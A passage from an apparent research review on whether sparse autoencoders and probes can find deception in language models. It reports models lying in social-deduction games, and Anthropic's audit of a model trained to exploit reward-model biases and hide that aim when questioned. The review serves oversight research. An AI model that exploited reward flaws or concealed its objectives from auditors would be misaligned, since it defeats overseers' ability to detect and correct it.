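The preprint gives good evidence that many models will lie in a game that rewards lying, although the prompt tells them to play ruthlessly. DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that this instruction rules out conclusions about spontaneous deception. The evidence about dictionaries is much weaker, and supports only the claim that a keyword search over labels returned little of use on these lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues mostly limit themselves to that claim, and leave open whether the problem is in the labels or the dictionaries.

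### Latents that distinguish impostors from crewmates

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used the same Llama model and also got their latents from Goodfire, but chose them differently. They took factual questions with their answers and added an instruction to pretend to be either honest or dishonest. They picked the latents that differed most between the two versions, then tested how well each one distinguished impostors from crewmates in Among Us.

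| Label of the latent | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud or deceptive behaviour | 0.675 |
| Deceptive or misleading claims in harmful content | 0.638 |
| The assistant explaining that it cannot deceive | 0.526 |
| Four latents about honesty, humility or factual answers | 0.500 each |
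| Contexts involving deception, lying or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

The best latent was about honesty, so a search limited to words for deception would have missed it. The four latents that scored exactly 0.500 probably never fired during the games, since a latent that is always zero ties on every pair.

The latent at 0.182 has the label that best matches a search for deception and lying, but it was more active on crewmates than on impostors in about 82% of pairs. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it responds to players analysing deception rather than deceiving, which would fit with how much of the game crewmates spend accusing others of lying. A researcher who expected a deception latent to fire on deceivers would have rejected it, although it separates the two roles almost as well as the latent for acts of deception.

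These scores may overstate how well the latents detect deception. The test labels are the players' roles, and impostors sometimes tell the truth to gain trust. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their methods may partly detect words about the role. An impostor's prompt lists actions that a crewmate never has, such as killing, so a latent could distinguish the roles without representing an intention to mislead.

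Steering failed here too. Impostors kept playing normally after small changes to the latents and began to hallucinate after larger ones. A latent can therefore distinguish deceptive players quite well without giving researchers a way to make the model more honest. The detection results from the two games don't really conflict, because one team selected latents by their labels and the other by their activations, and the first team measured activations on a different dictionary, trained on Gemma 2.

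### Probes on the same kinds of lies

Dense probes give some indication of whether a model's activations contain information about deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained one at a middle layer of Microsoft's Phi-4 on pairs of honest and dishonest texts from an earlier study. On Among Us, it had an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the latents there came from Llama. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, have also trained linear probes for strategic deception, in settings such as insider trading and role-play.

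*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares probes trained on the raw activations of Gemma 2 27B with probes trained on SAE latents at the same layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Both were trained on conversations with several kinds of lie. On most test sets, the SAE probes scored the same as the raw-activation probes or slightly lower. They improved some scores in a setting where the deception came with pressure to cause harm.

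Most of the information about lying survived in the latents, whereas the dictionary seemed to lose part of the concept in the harmful-intent results. If a search of this dictionary found no single deception latent, the concept would probably be spread over many latents. The researchers tested the latents at only one layer, so other layers may differ.

*AgentDecept* (2026) took records of Gemini agents working under pressure, replayed them through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and tested probes on GLM's activations for falsification, concealment and equivocation. The probes' main weakness was low sensitivity. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but at a false-alarm rate of 2% on neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

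A detector for all three kinds of deception caught 35.9% at the 2% rate. The probes measured what GLM represents while reading another model's deception, which may differ from what a model represents while it is deceiving someone.

### The hidden-objective audit

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether researchers could find a model's concealed aim without being told what it was. Chat models are usually trained to give answers that score highly with a reward model, a second model that imitates human judgements. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly, even where users would not want it.

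The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 faults in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned the general aim of exploiting such faults. They also trained it to hide this aim when questioned. Four teams then investigated the model.

| Team | What it could use | How it found the invented documents | Researcher-hours |
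|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights, training data, SAEs | A latent for reward-model biases | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights, training data, SAEs | Odd behaviour, then the same kind of latent | 31 |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, no SAEs | Starting the model's answers for it, then searching the data | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | It did not find them | more than 70 |

A single researcher found the fastest solution by running sentences about worrying behaviour through the model and reading the active latents. The second sentence tested, which stated that the assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviours, activated a latent for biases in reward models. This latent also activated on the invented documents, which made up only about 450 of the 4.5 million texts (0.01%) in the corpus the teams received.

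The model was hiding something, but the latent that led to the audit's solution was about reward models, not deception or secrecy. An auditor who had looked only for a deception latent might have found one, seen that it was inactive and moved on. In the second team's search, the useful latent ranked eighth on a prompt listing the strange behaviours the team had seen, so the team would have missed it by reading only the top five.

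The audit is a limited success for dictionaries. Marks and colleagues found that an ordinary search of the documents by meaning could have replaced the first team's use of latents, but could not have replaced every other use of them. They also found steering with latents related to honesty ineffective, but did not study this enough to be confident. The invented documents stated the key facts outright, which made the task easier than finding an aim that a model had picked up gradually.

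An independent researcher has since studied a public replication of this model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, using 3,573 prompts that each had one answer concealing the objective and one admitting it. By the researcher's count, 43 of about 65,000 latents were reliably more active on the concealing answers. One fired on stock phrases like "As an AI language model", and another on openings that praise the question. The praise latent also differed between the two kinds of answer in the original Llama model, so some of the signal comes from the wording. The difference disappeared when the researcher averaged over whole conversations instead of the answers alone. The analysis was informal and did not test whether any of these latents affect the model's behaviour.

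### How far an empty result would have reached

These searches differ in how much an empty result could have supported, because some covered a few latents and others a whole layer.

| Search | The most that an empty result would support | Why it would go no further |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and top latents in Claude 3 Sonnet | This search returned nothing | The researchers read only the most active latents |
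| Keyword search in the Secret Agenda | This search returned nothing | The search covered only latents with matching labels |
| Comparing all latents on insider trading | Weakly, that no latent in the dictionary tracks illegal trading | The groups did not separate lies from truths |
| Ten latents in Among Us | This search returned nothing | A latent had to stand out on factual questions before the researchers tested it |
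| Probes on latents in *Beyond Liars' Bench* | No latent in the dictionary tracks lying | A probe on the raw activations might still succeed |
| Probes on raw activations in *Beyond Liars' Bench* and *AgentDecept* | The layer's activations do not carry the concept in a form these probes can read | Another kind of classifier might read it |
| Reading latents in the hidden-objective audit | This search returned nothing | The auditors chose which sentences to try |

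None of these designs covered every layer, so none could support the claim that the model does not represent deception, much less that it cannot deceive. In the Secret Agenda, the labelled latents mostly did not activate on speeches that the researchers already knew to be lies, so it would have been wrong to infer honesty from their inactivity.

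## How often do dictionaries miss concepts known to be present?

The researchers who searched for deception did not know which features their models had, so they could not tell a correct empty result from a miss. Several teams have therefore tested dictionaries in smaller settings where the right answers are known, either because the concepts are plain facts about the input or because the researchers planted the features themselves. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had a latent for about 60% of the London boroughs. That test and the first-letter task work in a similar way, but each covers only one family of words.

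### Chess pieces and indirect objects

In 2024, before *SAEBench*, Karvonen and other colleagues trained SAEs on language models that had learned chess and Othello from game transcripts. The rules determine the position after every move, so the researchers knew whether properties such as "there is a knight on f3" held at any point. They found the highest F1 that any latent reached for each property and averaged these scores across all properties. They also tried to reconstruct the whole board from the latents that reliably indicated a property. The dictionaries recovered part of the board, but linear probes on the same activations did better.

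Facts about a board don't correspond exactly to the network's features. The Othello network described earlier distinguishes "mine" from "yours" instead of black from white, so a test for black and white stones would have counted misses for a distinction the network doesn't make.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda ran a similar test on ordinary sentences in the same year. They used GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, which completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. They generated every sentence from a template, so they knew which name was the indirect object, which name was repeated, and which name came first. This let them build a supervised dictionary with a direction for each value of each attribute. These directions reproduced the model's behaviour on the task well, so the concepts were present in the activations. The SAEs also had interpretable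 latents for the task, but changing them gave less control over the model's answer than changing the supervised directions did.

One cause was what they called occlusion, where a concept that affects the answer can get no clear latent because the same activations contain a slightly stronger concept. As a toy example, suppose every activation contains a name, with strength 5 along one of 20 perpendicular directions, and a position, with strength 4 in one of two opposite directions. A TopK dictionary has 20 latents and K = 1. The squared error is 4² = 16 if the active latent represents the name and 5² = 25 if it represents the position. Training therefore gives all 20 latents to names and none to positions, even though the positions are only 20% weaker and the model may rely on them just as much.

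Occlusion could hide deception if a stronger concept, such as dialogue or conflict, nearly always appeared with it. Makelov et al. also found the opposite problem, in which a binary attribute split into many narrow latents.

### Planted features

With artificial data, the researcher chooses the features and can therefore count exactly how many a dictionary finds. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, write the data as

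X = HV.

Each row of V is the direction of one planted feature. Each row of X is one artificial activation, and the matching row of H gives the strengths of all the features in it, most of them zero. The SAE is trained only on X and has to recover the directions in V. A common rule counts a feature as recovered if some latent's direction has a high enough cosine similarity with the feature's direction.

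Chen and colleagues also proposed a training method, Group Bias Adaptation, which sorts the latents into groups, sets a target for how often the latents in each group should fire, and adjusts their biases to meet it. In one experiment, they planted 4,096 features in 128 dimensions, with three present in each activation, and trained SAEs with 16,384 latents. Their method and TopK both recovered nearly all the features. This shows that a dictionary can recover nearly all the features even when there are 32 times as many features as dimensions, if the data are simple enough.

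Lamsiyah and colleagues report two less encouraging results from a later version of this work. They planted 128 features in the data and counted a feature as recovered at a similarity of 0.9.

| Method | Setting | Recovered | Number out of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | K = 20 | 98.4% | 126 |
| TopK | K = 50 | 23.4% | 30 |
| Group Bias Adaptation | target frequencies cover those of the features | 100% | 128 |
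| Group Bias Adaptation | target frequencies set wrongly | 3.9% | 5 |

The TopK result is the reverse of the problem in *Sparse but Wrong*, where too low a K made latents mix in each other's features. With K = 50, the SAE can rebuild an activation from so many combinations of latents that training puts little pressure on any of them to align with a planted feature. The frequency result has a similar cause, because a latent can't track a feature well if its training settings make it fire much more or less often than the feature occurs. A search of the worst of these dictionaries for a planted feature would have missed it about 96% of the time. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that the figures demonstrate sensitivity to assumptions and don't rank the methods for use on language models.

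In October 2026, Choi and colleagues compared six existing types of SAE on 16 kinds of artificial data. They varied the number of planted features from 3,072 to 12,288, in 768 dimensions. They also varied how unevenly the features occurred, from all equally common to a long-tailed distribution, as in Zipf's law, where a few features were very common and most were rare. Recovery was generally high when the features were few and similarly common, but it fell sharply with more features or a longer tail.

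A shortage of examples doesn't explain the failures. The researchers generated a million activations, each containing about 60 of 12,288 equally common features, so each feature appeared in about 4,900 activations. The TopK directions still had an average similarity of 0.18 to the planted ones, compared with 0.81 for about 6,000 features.

Choi and colleagues' method, ConSDL, recovered the planted features almost perfectly in all 16 settings. It replaces the encoder with the input-by-input optimisation described earlier, here used throughout training. It then corrects the shrinkage that the sparsity penalty causes, and penalises latents that fire together and point in similar directions. It takes more computation to train than an ordinary SAE.

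The true concepts in real activations are unknown, so Choi and colleagues trained each dictionary three times from different random starting points and measured how well the results agreed. On artificial data, this agreement correlated strongly with recovery (0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations). On four real vision and language models, ConSDL's directions had an average agreement of 0.84, which was higher than the roughly 0.71 for existing types of dictionary but well below ConSDL's near-perfect scores on artificial data. Choi and colleagues suggest that real activations may contain more concepts, with more uneven frequencies, and structure that doesn't consist of sparse sums of directions.

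Agreement between training runs also can't reveal a concept that every run leaves out, for example because it is too rare to get a latent. ConSDL's better recovery did not make labelled concepts easier to find in language models. On the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, its best single latents had an average AUROC of 0.73 in one model and 0.74 in another, about the same as those of the existing types.

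### Concepts in photographs

Photographs are a middle ground between planted features and free text, because people can label what is in them. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used bird photographs labeled for 312 attributes, such as bill shape, and everyday scenes labeled for 80 kinds of object. They ran the pictures through two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the resulting activations.

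To match latents to an attribute, the researchers recorded only whether each latent fired on each photograph. They picked the latent that best predicted the label, set aside the positive photographs on which it fired, then picked the one that best predicted the rest. They stopped when another latent no longer improved F1 or, in the main experiments, once they had three. A photograph counted as a match if any of the chosen latents fired. These small groups consistently matched the labels better than single latents did. When they allowed up to 20 latents in one dictionary, half of the 312 attributes needed five or fewer.

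Linear probes trained on the vision models' own output did much better than any of the SAEs. The output therefore contained information about the attributes, but the dictionaries captured only part of it in latents that a search could find.

The clearest miss was "purple underparts". In a TopK dictionary of 256 latents for CLIP, Klotz and colleagues looked at the four photographs that most strongly activated the matched latents, and none showed a bird with purple underparts. They attribute the miss to rarity, since very few birds in the set have this colouring, but they didn't test this by adding more examples. The dictionary's size may also have contributed, since it had too few latents to have a separate one for each of the 312 labelled attributes.

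Some apparent misses came from the labels. For "striped breast", the top photographs mostly showed stripes, but one had been labelled wrongly. For "orange upperparts", the latents responded to orange birds, but in three of the four pictures the orange was on the underside. Whether that counts as a miss depends on whether the model distinguishes the colour of a bird's back from that of its belly, which can't be determined from the labels.

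### Why chance matches must be subtracted

The search for purple underparts returned the wrong latents. A procedure that picks the best match always returns something, and the best match improves as the number of candidates grows, even if none of them is meaningful.

Klotz and colleagues measured this with an SAE whose weights were random and untrained. Its matching score rose steadily as they widened it from 128 to 4,096 latents, for both vision models and both sets of pictures. The latents had learned nothing, but a larger pool was more likely to contain one that fired on the right photographs by chance.

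A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 5 of 100 photographs show a concept, and each latent fires on 5 photographs chosen at random. If h of those 5 show the concept, the latent's precision, recall and F1 are all h/5. The table shows what F1 to expect from the best of many such latents.

| Number of random latents | Chance that at least one gets 3 or more right | Expected F1 of the best one |
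|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 0.05 |
| 128 | 7% | 0.40 |
| 4,096 | 91% | 0.59 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 0.80 |

A dictionary of a million meaningless latents would therefore appear to contain a good match for almost any concept tested this way. If a real dictionary of that size lacked 40 of 100 concepts, a search with so few examples could return a convincing latent for most of the 40, and the researcher would report far too few misses.

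To correct for this, Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same width. For example, suppose a trained dictionary with 128 latents scores 0.55 and one with 4,096 scores 0.65. Subtracting the untrained scores in the table leaves 0.15 for the smaller dictionary and 0.06 for the larger one. In the bird experiments, the corrected scores of two types of SAE peaked at 256 and 512 latents and then fell.

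Subtracting the chance score can also be too harsh. A latent in the larger dictionary that tracks a concept with an F1 of 0.60 would score only 0.01 after subtraction, since chance gives 0.59. A researcher can tell a real match from a lucky one by testing the chosen latent on new photographs, where a real match would stay near 0.60 and a lucky one would drop to about 0.05. Using more examples also lowers the chance score. With 50 positives among 1,000 photographs, and latents that fire on 50 each, the best of 4,096 random latents would reach an F1 of only about 0.2.

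Neither correction removes latents that respond only to something that accompanies the concept. To test for these, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect. For example, a latent for spots should switch on when a bird's plain breast becomes spotted, and a latent for umbrellas should switch off when an umbrella is removed from a street. They kept 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero on this test.

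In TopK dictionaries trained on CLIP's output for the bird photographs, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller width and then declined sharply. Wider dictionaries had apparently gained latents that matched the labels by responding to something other than the labelled concept. For example, the top four pictures for one latent that matched "sports ball" in the scenes were all about tennis, and one of them had no ball in it. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate widths, whereas Templeton and colleagues' frequency rule implies that only very wide dictionaries will cover rare concepts.

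### Crosscoders and false absences

The best-documented case of researchers mistaking a present concept for an absent one comes from comparing base models with chat models. A base model only continues text, and developers usually make a chat model by training a base model further on conversations. To find out what the extra training adds, researchers at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, an SAE that learns one dictionary for both models. Each latent has one activation, z, and two directions, d_base and d_chat, for reconstructing the activations of the base and chat models.

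The two directions may differ in length. If a latent's direction in the base model shrinks to zero, the latent contributes nothing there, and it seems natural to conclude that the chat model has a concept that the base model lacks. The usual measure is

½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / the larger of the two lengths).

The score is 0.5 when the lengths are the same and 1 when the base direction is zero. Researchers call a latent "chat-only" if its score is 0.9 or more.

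Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a crosscoder with an L1 penalty on the middle layers of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It produced 3,176 latents that were classed as chat-only because their decoder vectors for the base model had zero length. They found that most of the concepts these latents represent were also present in the base model, and that the loss had caused the zero lengths in two ways.

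The first is complete shrinkage. The crosscoder's sparsity penalty for each latent is

λz(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖).

As in an ordinary SAE, the penalty shrinks a latent's contribution by λ/2, here in each model separately. Suppose λ = 5 and a concept has a strength of 7.5 in the chat model and 2.5 in the base model. The latent then contributes 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 in the chat model and 2.5 − 2.5 = 0 in the base model. It scores 1 on the measure and looks entirely new, although the base model represents the concept a third as strongly as the chat model does. The true strengths would have given a score of 0.83, too low to count as chat-only.

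The other cause is latent decoupling, in which the base model's version of the concept ends up in other latents. Suppose both models represent a concept equally strongly. The crosscoder could use one shared latent that fires at 1 with two directions of length 1, for a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. It could also use a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that always fire together, for a penalty of λ + λ = 2λ. The reconstruction would be identical, so the loss doesn't favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found evidence of this in pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with a cosine similarity of 1.

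### The test and the fix

To check whether the base model really lacked a concept, Minder and colleagues went back to its activations. They took each chat-only latent's direction in the chat model and asked how much of it they would have to add, whenever the latent fired, to explain the base model's activations h as well as possible. They call this latent scaling. The best multiple β minimises the sum of ‖βz d_chat − h‖² over all tokens, which gives

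β = Σ z(d_chat · h) / Σ z²‖d_chat‖².

They calculated β for each model and divided the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is about equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, with a direction of length 1 and z = 5, β is 0.5 in the base model and 1.5 in the chat model, so the ratio is 1/3, which matches the true ratio of strengths.

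Repeating the calculation separately on the reconstruction of the base activations and on the reconstruction error shows which cause is responsible. If the concept appears in the error, the penalty has shrunk its base direction, and if it appears in the reconstruction, other latents are carrying it. Minder and colleagues counted a latent as genuinely specific to the chat model only if the ratio was below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. Most of the 3,176 latents failed this test. The original length measure could not have revealed this, because it uses only the crosscoder's directions, not the base model's activations.

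To fix this, they replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. Without a penalty on length, shrinking a useful base direction to zero doesn't lower the loss. Decoupling also becomes wasteful, because a separate pair of latents takes up two of the limited places for active latents, while a shared latent takes up one. Both crosscoders had an L0 of 100. The BatchTopK version marked fewer latents as chat-only than the L1 version, but most of them passed the test, and it found more genuinely chat-specific latents. The researchers saw similar effects in chat models from the Llama 3 family and in models trained further for reasoning and medical knowledge.

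To check whether the latents affected behaviour, they then added groups of them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far the output was from the chat model's normal output. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the top 3,176 latents that looked most chat-specific reduced this distance by 50% on the first few words of a reply, while the other half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking latents by latent scaling identified the more important half, but ranking them by length didn't.

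Over whole replies, the new crosscoder's reconstruction error still contained at least as much of the difference between the models as its latents did.

### From known concepts to deception

None of these tests gives a miss rate a researcher could apply to a search for deception in a large model. In the planted data, recovery ranged from 3.9% to 100%, depending on settings the researchers controlled. On real activations, nobody knows which settings would be right, and the best settings for common concepts may be wrong for deception.

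The planted features were also easier to separate than most real concepts. Chen and colleagues prove that the data determine the features, up to small errors and splitting, under certain conditions. One condition is that, among the cases where a feature occurs, any other given feature occurs in only a tiny share, well below 1/√n for n features. For a million features, 1/√n is 0.1%. If 40% of deceptive passages contained dialogue, to take an invented figure, the overlap would be at least 400 times too high. Crowding also makes features harder to separate. Choi and colleagues' hardest setting had 16 features per dimension, but the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million alive latents. If each tracked a separate feature in a model with 4,096 dimensions, there would be about 2,900 features per dimension.

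The photograph and board-game tests used real networks, but with concepts that people can check by looking, such as whether a bird's back is orange. People may never agree on whether a misleading silence is deception. A dictionary could therefore score badly on deception either because it lacks a latent for it or because the model classifies some cases differently than people do. Rarity is probably less of a problem for deception in general than for purple underparts, though not for the narrower case of an AI system deceiving its own user.

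The crosscoder result is the closest to the deception case because it comes from a real language model and includes abstract concepts such as refusal. However, Minder and colleagues studied small models and mainly one middle layer, and they make no firm claims about larger models. The planted-feature tests measure the share of present features that a dictionary misses, while the crosscoder test measures the share of apparent absences that are false. The second share can be high even when the first is low. Suppose two models share 9,900 concepts and the chat model has 100 of its own. If a crosscoder wrongly marks 3% of the shared concepts as chat-only and also marks all 100 new ones, it reports 397 concepts as absent from the base model, but 297 of them (75%) are present.

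## Could a dictionary list every concept a model has?

A researcher with a complete list of a model's features wouldn't need to know how often searches miss. They could read the whole list, and if no entry concerned deceiving users, the model would have no such feature. This idea, now called enumerative safety, motivated some of Anthropic's early research on superposition.

### Enumerative safety

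*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) says that safety researchers want to make claims like "a model will never lie". Ordinary testing can't establish such claims, because it measures average behaviour over a set of inputs, and the worst behaviour may occur on inputs outside that set. Olah suggested that a complete set of features might give researchers "a hook to enumerate over" and so, in some sense, cover everything the model does. He called this idea vague and highly speculative.

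He also pointed to a longer sketch in Anthropic's 2022 paper on superposition. Since a model of the world will include lying, a researcher might try to show that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, the chains of computation that produce particular behaviours. This is a subtler goal than a list without deception on it.

Either version of the argument needs four premises:

1. The model's representations consist of separate features that someone could count.
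2. The list leaves none of them out.
3. Another competent researcher would arrive at the same list.
4. Someone can tell what every entry means.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is complete, unique and atomic. A set is atomic if its units don't break down into smaller ones.

### Are there separate features to count?

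*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that a dictionary can list every concept a model has only if all of the model's features are directions and each direction has a meaning that people can understand in isolation. The first condition is the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak form, that some features are directions, isn't enough.

The essay's example of a feature without such a meaning is the counter in a program that repeats a step several times. The counter is a single variable with a clear purpose, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a language model had a feature like this, reading the texts that activate it would probably explain very little about it.

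Counting features also assumes that concepts have natural boundaries. "Dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds, and there is no obvious way to decide which a list should contain. Gao and colleagues noted that a wide enough SAE could learn one latent for every data point, so making the dictionary wider doesn't settle the question.

The essay's most serious objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without storing any statement of it. A chess program might move its knights correctly by looking up a rule, or by using many separate procedures that together produce the same moves. In the second case, a search of its memory for the rule would not find it.

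This objection weakens a common argument that dictionaries are incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name London boroughs for which its largest dictionary had no latent, but this is evidence of missing features only if the model has to store each borough as a direction. The objection is an even bigger problem for enumerative safety. If a model could mislead people out of habit, without any feature for deception, a complete and accurate list of its features would not reveal this.

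The essay makes a conceptual case and doesn't report an experiment showing that language models hold much of their knowledge this way. Its author works on SAEs and thinks they can be useful even if the strong hypothesis is false.

### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries are complete by moving latents from one into another, a method they call SAE stitching. They used eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and two public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

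Suppose an activation is g + n, where g and n are perpendicular unit vectors. A small dictionary has a latent for g but none for n, so its squared error is 1. A researcher now adds one latent from a larger dictionary, and this latent fires at 1.

- If the new latent points along n, the reconstruction becomes g + n and the error falls to 0. Leask and colleagues call this a novel latent, because it supplies information that the small dictionary lacked.
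- If it points along g, the reconstruction becomes 2g and the error rises to 2. This is a reconstruction latent, which repeats what the small dictionary already had.

Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so the team sorted the latents by direction. In GPT-2, they counted a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Adding novel latents tended to improve the reconstruction, while adding the others tended to make it worse. The team chose the cut-off after exploring the data and used 0.4 for Gemma, so some latents are probably in the wrong group.

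They then expanded a dictionary from 768 latents to 12,288 through four doublings. At each doubling, they first added the novel latents, then replaced groups of old latents with the reconstruction latents that resembled them. Both steps lowered the error on average. Adding novel latents raised L0, while the replacements lowered it on average because the larger dictionary could represent the same information with fewer active latents.

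Every smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, and part of its error came from information it lacked. But stitching can't show that a dictionary is complete. The widest dictionary has no wider one to test it against, and even if wider dictionaries stopped adding novel latents, SAEs trained the same way on the same text could all be missing the same features.

### Splitting the Einstein latent

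Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first SAE's latents. These directions are the columns of the first SAE's decoder matrix D, not activations of the language model. The meta-SAE represents each direction as a sum of a few more basic ones, called meta-latents. For example, a GPT-2 latent for Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others.

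With invented numbers, the Einstein direction might be

0.6 × scientist + 0.5 × Germany + 0.4 × famous person + r,

where the three named directions are perpendicular unit vectors and r is what they don't explain. The named parts account for 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 77% of the squared length, leaving 23% for r. The remainder might contain whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. So the split shows that the latent has shared ingredients, but the model could still have a feature for Einstein himself.

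The meta-latents resembled latents in smaller dictionaries. Widening a dictionary thus adds missing information but also replaces general entries with combinations of them. Leask and colleagues conclude that training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce canonical units, and are unsure whether such units exist.

If entries aren't atomic, a reader can also wrongly infer from a missing entry that the model lacks the concept. Someone reading a dictionary without the Einstein latent would find entries for scientists, Germany and fame, and might conclude that the model had no representation of Einstein. A plan to deceive a user could likewise appear only as entries for false statements, what the listener doesn't know and gaining an advantage, none of which would look alarming in a list.

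### Changing only the random seed

Two SAEs trained on the same activations with the same settings can produce different lists, because an SAE's weights start out as random numbers. In Paulo and Belrose (2025), Llama 3 8B dictionaries that differed only in their starting weights shared just 30% of their 131,000 latents.

Each run may find a different part of a much larger set of features. The overlap between runs can then be used to estimate the size of that set, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. If every feature were equally easy to find, an overlap of 30% would mean that each dictionary contained 30% of the features. The total would be 131,000 / 0.3, or about 440,000, and ten runs together would find about 97% of them. But common features are easier to find than rare ones, so the overlap consists largely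 of common features and the true total would be higher.

Another reading is that many of the latents that don't recur are accidents of training and don't track any feature, in which case the total could be much smaller. We can't tell from the overlap alone which reading is right. If the first is right, someone whose search found nothing should train more dictionaries and search them all, but if the second is right, doing so would mostly give them more accidental latents to read.

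Later work has made the lists more consistent. ConSDL, by Choi and colleagues, improved agreement between runs on both the latents' directions and their activations. Agreement on activations was 35.9% higher than the average of six existing kinds of SAE. Nelson and colleagues also report that their identifiable SAE is more stable than ordinary TopK dictionaries. Choi and colleagues caution that earlier studies differ in width, sparsity and training procedure, so their claimed gains are hard to compare.

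### When data determine a unique dictionary

A method's results can be unstable because the training is poor or because several answers fit the data equally well. Identifiability is the mathematical question of when only one answer fits. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a small example that two explanations fit. In it, a layer has only two possible activations, u and v, and each occurs half the time.

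| Explanation | Hidden concepts | What each concept produces |
|---|---|---|
| First | a (75% of cases), b (25%) | a gives u two-thirds of the time and v otherwise; b always gives v |
| Second | c (50%), d (50%) | c always gives u; d always gives v |

Under the first explanation, an activation of v means that b is present in half the cases. Under the second, it always means that d is present. More data can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same activations. A researcher can choose between them only by adding an assumption. For example, assuming that a concept always produces the same activation would rule out the first explanation.

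Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, set out assumptions that give a unique dictionary. They write the activation for an input x as

f(x) = A z(x),

where the M columns of A are feature directions of length one and z(x) lists how strongly each feature is present. They need three conditions.

**Sparsity.** At most K entries of z(x) are above zero, and none are negative.

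**Distinct directions.** For some fixed γ > 0,

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries. This stops features from cancelling each other out. If two sparse lists z and z′ gave the same activation, then A(z − z′) would be zero. Their difference has at most 2K non-zero entries, so the condition forces ‖z − z′‖ to be zero as well, and the two lists must be the same.

**Richness.** Every set of K features must occur together, in varied enough proportions. If K = 2 and red and triangle always appeared together at equal strength, all the activations for that pair would lie on one line, and a single direction for red triangles would fit them as well as two separate directions. Formally, the activations of each set of K features must not fit inside a finite number of smaller subspaces.

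Peng and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, no other dictionary can reproduce every activation exactly with fewer than K active features per input. A dictionary with fewer than M entries would need at least 2K active features on some input. With M entries and K active features, the only solution is A, with its columns in any order.

Nelson and colleagues study a more practical question, which is whether two training runs would give nearly the same result. They use a two-sided version of the condition on directions, the restricted isometry property:

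(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

Two latents with opposite directions violate the condition, because if both fire at 1, ‖z‖² is 2 but Dz is zero. Trained dictionaries often contain such pairs, because ordinary latents can't be negative. The identifiable SAE lets latents take negative values, so a single latent can cover both directions.

Nobody can check the property for every combination of latents, because a dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 10¹⁴⁶ possible sets of 50. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for combinations that occur in the data, where they can measure it in a trained SAE.

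They also need a form of richness. Let S and S′ be the sets of latents active on two independent inputs. For any two latents i and j, the inputs must sometimes share i and nothing else, and sometimes one must contain i and the other j with no overlap:

P(S ∩ S′ = {i}) > 0 and P(i ∈ S, j ∈ S′, S ∩ S′ = ∅) > 0.

This rule fails when one concept implies another. If every phishing email activates a general deception latent, two inputs can never share only the phishing latent.

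### Do language models meet the conditions?

None of these 2026 papers shows that the activations of a language model meet all the conditions.

| Condition | What researchers know about language models |
|---|---|
| Activations are sums of a few feature directions | Peng and colleagues assume this; quantities that vary along a curve may not fit |
| Features that occur together have distinct directions | Nelson and colleagues find this approximately true of latents in trained dictionaries, which may not match the model's features |
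| Features occur in varied combinations | False wherever one concept always implies another |
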